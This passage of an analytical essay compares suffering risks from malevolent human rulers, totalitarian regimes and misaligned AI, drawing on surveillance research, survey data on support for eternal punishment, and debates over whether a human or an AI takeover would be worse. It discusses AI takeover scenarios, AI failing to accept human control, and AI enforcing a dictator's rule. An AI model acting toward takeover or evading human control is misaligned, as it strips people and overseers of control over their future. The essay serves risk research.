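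Technology could remove each of these causes. Drugs or other treatments that greatly extended a ruler's life would postpone the succession. Better surveillance or personality tests could keep doubters out of the leadership. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and no richer neighbours to make its officials doubt their system. Advanced AI with static goals, which Caplan did not discuss at length, could also enforce a ruler's programme after the ruler's death and would never abandon it.

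Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government emerging within the next thousand years and then lasting at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 25% if a world government formed, and at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall. He evidently thought that surviving rival countries were a far better protection than anything inside the regime. These are one economist's guesses, made long before current AI, and they cover totalitarian governments of every kind, not only those under a malevolent leader.

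In a more recent profile of stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare divides the danger into three questions: whether totalitarian regimes will arise, whether one could dominate the world, and whether it could then last. Totalitarian regimes have arisen several times, but there is no precedent for the other two steps. The regimes usually cited as examples neither spread worldwide nor lasted.

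A regime with only a one in a thousand chance of collapsing each year would have a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for ten thousand. To be effectively permanent, a regime must therefore become steadily harder to overthrow. AI might make this possible by storing the ruler's values in many copies and checking them for errors, and by detecting opposition before it could organise. However, Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* suggests that large societies may be too complex for any intelligence to understand and control perfectly. The article criticises predictions of an AI takeover, but a human dictator who relied on AI would face the same problem. The problem would be smaller for a ruler willing to kill or imprison most of the population, because a smaller and more frightened society is easier to control.

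### What surveillance has done so far

Economists and political scientists have begun to measure how digital surveillance affects authoritarian rule, mostly in China. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. After unrest in an area, the local authorities bought more facial recognition technology. The paper could not measure directly whether this prevented later protests, so it looked at the effect of weather that makes protest more likely. Such weather had less effect in places that had already invested heavily in the technology. Firms that won the contracts went on to develop more software for both the state and private customers, so repression and innovation supported each other.

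The design is clever, but if the authorities who buy cameras also become better at keeping protests out of the news, recorded unrest will fall by more than actual unrest. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) uses different outcomes, comparing changes in Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance systems at different times. After adopting them, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government unable to identify its enemies must keep the whole population fairly content, but once it knows who they are, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

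The two studies support the conclusion that surveillance makes repression easier and more precise, and so gives a ruler less reason to keep people satisfied. They don't come close to showing that AI can make a regime permanent, because they measure effects over a few years in a state that still depends on human police, officials and party members. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid restrictions despite one of the most extensive surveillance systems in the world. Within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions, though it may have had other reasons to do so.

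### Losing power without a villain

People might lose control of their future even if no tyrant tried to take it and every AI did what its operator asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Wages have made up around 60% of American national income for more than a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. In countries that live on oil revenue, this dependence is weaker, so governments can buy the loyalty of key groups and pay less attention to everyone else. AI could make every country more like an oil state, because taxes on AI companies would replace taxes on wages and machines would replace the police.

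So far, this process helps a tyrant, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken rulers as well. A company that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a state that governs at human speed may fall behind a faster rival. Politicians would come to rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones, and they would need more AI to check that advice. People might still hold the highest offices while AI, in effect, made the important decisions. A dictator could likewise be free to build palaces and execute ministers but unable to slow down the military or the economy without risking defeat. The dictator's cruelty would still matter to those within reach, but it would have less influence on the long-term future.

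One reply is that competition constrains a ruler only while rivals exist. A dictator who controlled the whole world could tolerate inefficiency and insist on making any decision personally. Gradual disempowerment therefore weakens the case for a malevolent ruler's influence most in a world of several competing powers, and least under the world government that Caplan feared. Another reply is that if the AI is aligned with its operator, a ruler can ask it whether control is slipping away and expect an honest answer. Kulveit and colleagues could respond that knowing about the problem is not enough, because a state that gives up the advantages of AI on its own will fall behind the others. That is a serious difficulty for a small country, but less so for two or three leading powers that could negotiate a common limit.

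The process may also be less smooth than the scenario requires. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment, political upheaval or war could interrupt that progress, since AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors. An interruption would give people time to regain some control, but it could also produce broken institutions, which Althaus and Baumann argue give ruthless people an advantage.

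## How bad each outcome would be

If a controller has secured lasting power and can do what it wants, how much suffering follows depends largely on its motives, and on whether deliberate harm would outweigh the harm that powerful agents cause without wanting it.

### Cruelty and indifference

Most suffering today is not deliberate. Disease, hunger and old age cause much of it. Farming and fishing kill hundreds of billions of animals a year, though hardly anyone wants them to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus and co-authors, February 2026) predicts that deliberate harm will plausibly become the main cause of suffering. Deaths from infection and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800, largely because people learned to prevent them. A civilisation with far greater powers could prevent almost any harm it wanted to, so outcomes would increasingly depend on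 what powerful agents valued.

Incidental harm is also easier to prevent through bargaining. A farmer who wants to sell cheap meat doesn't want the animal to suffer, and would probably accept a painless method that cost the same. One reader objected that wild animals already suffer far more than the victims of any ideology, so people who want to preserve nature as it is might be the greater danger. One of the authors replied that such people don't value the pain itself, and might let others remove it in exchange for resources. A sadist could not accept that bargain without giving up the suffering they want.

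This reasoning holds only if removing incidental suffering takes few resources and someone with power cares enough to use them. Animal farming is a discouraging precedent, because better technology and greater wealth have so far led to more intensive farming. The same could happen with digital minds, computer programs that can feel. If suffering made them slightly more productive, or if nobody checked whether they suffered, an indifferent ruler or AI might run trillions of them in misery. Althaus and his co-authors acknowledge that doubts about whether such minds matter morally could make outsiders reluctant to intervene.

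*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, rates a lasting totalitarian takeover of the world as moderate to high in severity and low in plausibility. It gives question marks on both measures for disasters that involve no obvious dystopia, a category that includes continued animal suffering and suffering AI. These ratings are first impressions, and Martin defines severity as the chance of an existential catastrophe, so they do not distinguish a painless extinction from a future full of torture.

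Whether malevolence or indifference would cause more harm depends on the number of victims and the intensity of their pain. Someone who tries to hurt people can cause much worse pain than an indifferent process would, but may want fewer victims. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that most malevolent people have fairly self-centred and opportunistic desires, so others could perhaps buy them off. Most selfish people would presumably be content with a galaxy or two, whereas fanatics are more likely to want the whole universe to conform to their ideology. Althaus writes in a short forum post that sadists enjoy inflicting suffering, while fanatics may think it morally good to inflict it on wrongdoers, a group that could include most of humanity. On this view, a sadist with no ideology might do less damage than a sincere fanatic, and a leader who was both sadistic and fanatical would be worse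 than either.

### Fates worse than extinction

A misaligned AI would usually have no reason to be cruel. Yudkowsky made this argument in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a 2017 entry on the AI alignment website Arbital. He used "hyperexistential risk" to mean any outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argued that most simple goals would lead a powerful AI to rearrange the world in a way that merely kills people. To produce something worse, the AI would have to single out the conditions that people dread most, and most goals have nothing to do with those.

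The danger is greater for an AI that is almost aligned. Suppose developers built an AI to maximise V, a complete account of human values. An AI that minimises V would differ from it only by a minus sign, so a small error could turn the best possible AI into the worst. An enemy could also exploit V, because the most effective way to threaten the AI would be to threaten whatever outcome V ranks lowest.

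Yudkowsky considered adding a decoy to the AI's values, such as a rule that the worst possible event is the appearance of a certain string of characters on a piece of paper. If the sign of its values flipped, the AI would cover the universe with harmless paper. But a capable AI would notice that the rule served only to attract such accidents and threats, and would leave it out of any successor it built. He preferred that early AI systems perform limited tasks without a full account of human values. The people training them would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". A reader pointed out that such an AI would have no preference between the two if it ever had to choose.

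This advice is hard to follow with language models, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and so contain detailed information about what people fear. That information does not by itself give them a motive to use it, and Yudkowsky's argument is still a good reason to expect most AI takeovers to involve little deliberate cruelty. But the average severity of AI takeovers could depend on a few exceptions, such as an AI that carried out a threat. A sadistic ruler does not need an accident to reach the narrow range of worst outcomes, because the ruler knows what people dread and wants to bring it about.

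### Fanaticism and the worst atrocities

As evidence of what people do on purpose, Althaus and his co-authors listed 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. These episodes killed 266 million people in total, and the ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68%. The researchers classify fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten. The other two are the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between great powers.

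They then classified the episodes that each killed more than 500,000 people and together killed 253 million. They attributed 174 million of these deaths (69%) to fanatical actors and 40 million (16%) to non-fanatical ones. The remaining 39 million fall into neither group, presumably because the motives were mixed or unclear. Totalitarian regimes caused 153 million of the deaths, and fanatics ran the regimes responsible for 138 million of those. Outside totalitarian regimes, fanatics caused only about 36 million of the 100 million deaths. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of fanatical beliefs from that of total power using these figures.

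The authors say they are not historians and many of their classifications are uncertain. They counted only intentional killing, which excludes the famines in British India (25 to 30 million deaths) and the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward (about 30 million). Including these famines would lower the fanatical share from 69% to about 66% if the Great Leap Forward is attributed to fanaticism, and to about 56% if it isn't. They applied the rule unevenly, since their totals for the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and the Congo include deaths from hunger and disease. Adjusting for world population would probably bring the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduce the number of fanatical entries from eight to seven. None of this overturns the finding that fanaticism played a part in most of the killing.

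A commenter objected that the Mongols killed on a vast scale simply to build an empire, so abolishing fanaticism would prevent another Hitler but not another Genghis Khan. The commenter blamed imbalances of power, which also allowed European colonisers to overwhelm the peoples they conquered, and argued that such imbalances would lead to just as many deaths without ideology. One of the authors replied that overwhelming power can also keep the peace, as American power largely did after the Cold War, so the values of whoever holds it matter most. The author added that someone who only wanted conquest would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever and would be more open to compromise than a fanatic.

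The reply is persuasive about eternal torture but weaker about history, because starting the count in 1800 leaves out the Mongols and most of the Atlantic slave trade. Fanaticism is also a loose category. When another reader raised the massacre of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which the United States encouraged, an author attributed it largely to fanatical anti-communism. If any sufficiently brutal campaign counts as fanatical, then the link between fanaticism and brutality is partly true by definition.

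The table is even less informative about malevolence. The authors believe that leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strong dark traits, so the same atrocities could be evidence of either fanaticism or malevolence. The table lists only intentional killings, so it can't show whether deliberate harm exceeds incidental harm. Deaths are also a poor measure of suffering, as the authors acknowledge. They estimate that North Korea's government has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, far too few for the top ten, but most of the country's 26 million people live in misery.

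### Support for eternal punishment

To find out how many people might want extreme suffering for its own sake, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept 1,084 after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave no valid age or seriously contradicted themselves. One such contradiction was giving estimates of the percentage of people who deserve extremely happy lives and the percentage who deserve unbearable pain forever that added up to more than 110%.

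The main statement was that, if there were no hell, people should create one to punish everyone evil with extreme suffering forever. Some participants may have agreed carelessly, so the count includes only those who also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves such a fate. Between 11% and 14% of participants met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% did in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The figures were somewhat lower for two similar statements about building a system of eternal pain.

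The answers are weak evidence of what anyone would do. Someone paid per survey may read quickly and treat the question as a chance to condemn evil people. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with the statement about hell, but only 10.5% also gave the other two answers, and only 13% of the original sample had passed the checks. Some of the difference between countries may also come from recruitment, because the main British and American samples came from one website and those from the other four countries came from another. Among Americans, 39% of participants from the first site were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% from the second.

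Support for creating a hell correlated with sadism at 0.25, measured on a scale that does not mention whether anyone deserves to suffer. It also correlated with several statements expressing fanatical attitudes, at 0.26 to 0.37. These correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.25 means that differences in sadism account for only about 6% of the variation in support, so many of those who endorsed eternal punishment were probably not especially sadistic.

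If the survey captures a real wish in even a small fraction of respondents, even a ruler who is not unusually cruel might use advanced AI to punish enemies forever. Many people have violent fantasies about criminals that they would never act on, partly because doing so is difficult and repellent. But the authors suggest that AI could make carrying out such a wish almost as easy as answering a survey question.

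### Human takeover and AI takeover

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson leaned tentatively towards the view in the title. He first compared a typical AI with a typical person. He argued that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers train AI to be helpful, harmless and honest and can watch its behaviour much more closely than a person's. He considered the AI models of the time kinder and more patient than most people, and expected future ones to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

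However, the relevant comparison is between the AI systems and the people who would actually seize the world, not between the average AI and the average person. Suppose that only those whose values fall below a certain point attempt a takeover. AI systems might have better values on average but vary much more, because nobody knows what future systems will want. The AI systems below that point could then be worse than the people below it.

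Davidson thought this picture too simple, because an agent's willingness to seize power depends less on how good its ultimate goals are than on whether it respects laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent goals. The kind of person who would take over the world is probably self-obsessed and may well have strong dark traits. Davidson also thought sadism and revenge much more likely in humans than in AI.

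One of his arguments, however, suggests that a leader with dark traits might behave better once in secure control. People with these traits often do harm because it is useful to them, and a world leader with amazing technology and unlimited wealth would have much less to gain from it. This is plausible for a ruler who is merely callous. Many tyrants used terror to deter rebels and extract information, and a ruler with a perfectly loyal robot army would not need it for either purpose. But Althaus and his co-authors note that the torture in Nazi and Soviet camps often seemed to exceed anything these purposes required, and a sadistic ruler in secure control would no longer need to hold back.

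Davidson's critics mostly disputed his optimism about AI. Like MIRI, some doubted that good behaviour in training reveals much about an AI's goals. They also expected developers to rely more on training by trial and error, which has often produced goals nobody intended. Davidson partly agreed, and worried that AI trained mainly on automated tasks might pursue efficiency and progress for their own sake and fill the future with things of no value to people.

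Other critics argued that a human ruler would probably keep people alive. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, and most human desires, even for domination, require other people. A dictator might also die or have a change of heart. One reply was that no one has ever had enough power to test this. A ruler might replace most people with AI companions designed to be more agreeable, and could use AI to avoid dying. The objection is still strong if the concern is lost value, because humanity might recover from a dictatorship it survives but could not recover from extinction. It is weaker if the concern is suffering, because a sadist needs living victims.

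### A worked comparison

The table gives an invented example of how these judgements combine. Probability is the chance of gaining control and then deciding the outcome, the first two terms of the three-part test from the beginning. Severity is the average amount of suffering that would follow, in arbitrary units. The last column gives every outcome a severity of 1, as if all three destroyed the future's value equally.

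| Controller | Probability | Severity in suffering | Expected suffering | Expected loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 30% | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Self-interested ruler | 5% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Malevolent ruler | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

With these numbers, malevolent rulers account for about 86% of the expected suffering but only 1.4% of the expected loss of value, and the three controllers rank in opposite order on the two measures. Misaligned AI is 60 times as likely to decide the outcome, so a malevolent ruler must cause more than 60 times as much suffering to contribute more to the expected total, and the example assumes 1,000 times as much.

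The averages hide variation within each category that could change the ranking. If one misaligned AI in 60 hit Yudkowsky's narrow target and caused as much suffering as the malevolent ruler, misaligned AI would contribute slightly more than malevolent rulers do. So would self-interested rulers if one in ten wanted an eternal hell for their enemies. Malevolent rulers may also vary more than the table implies. If only one in 20 used their power to cause suffering on the greatest scale, and the rest behaved like ordinary selfish rulers, their contribution would fall from 0.05 to about 0.003, the same as misaligned AI's.
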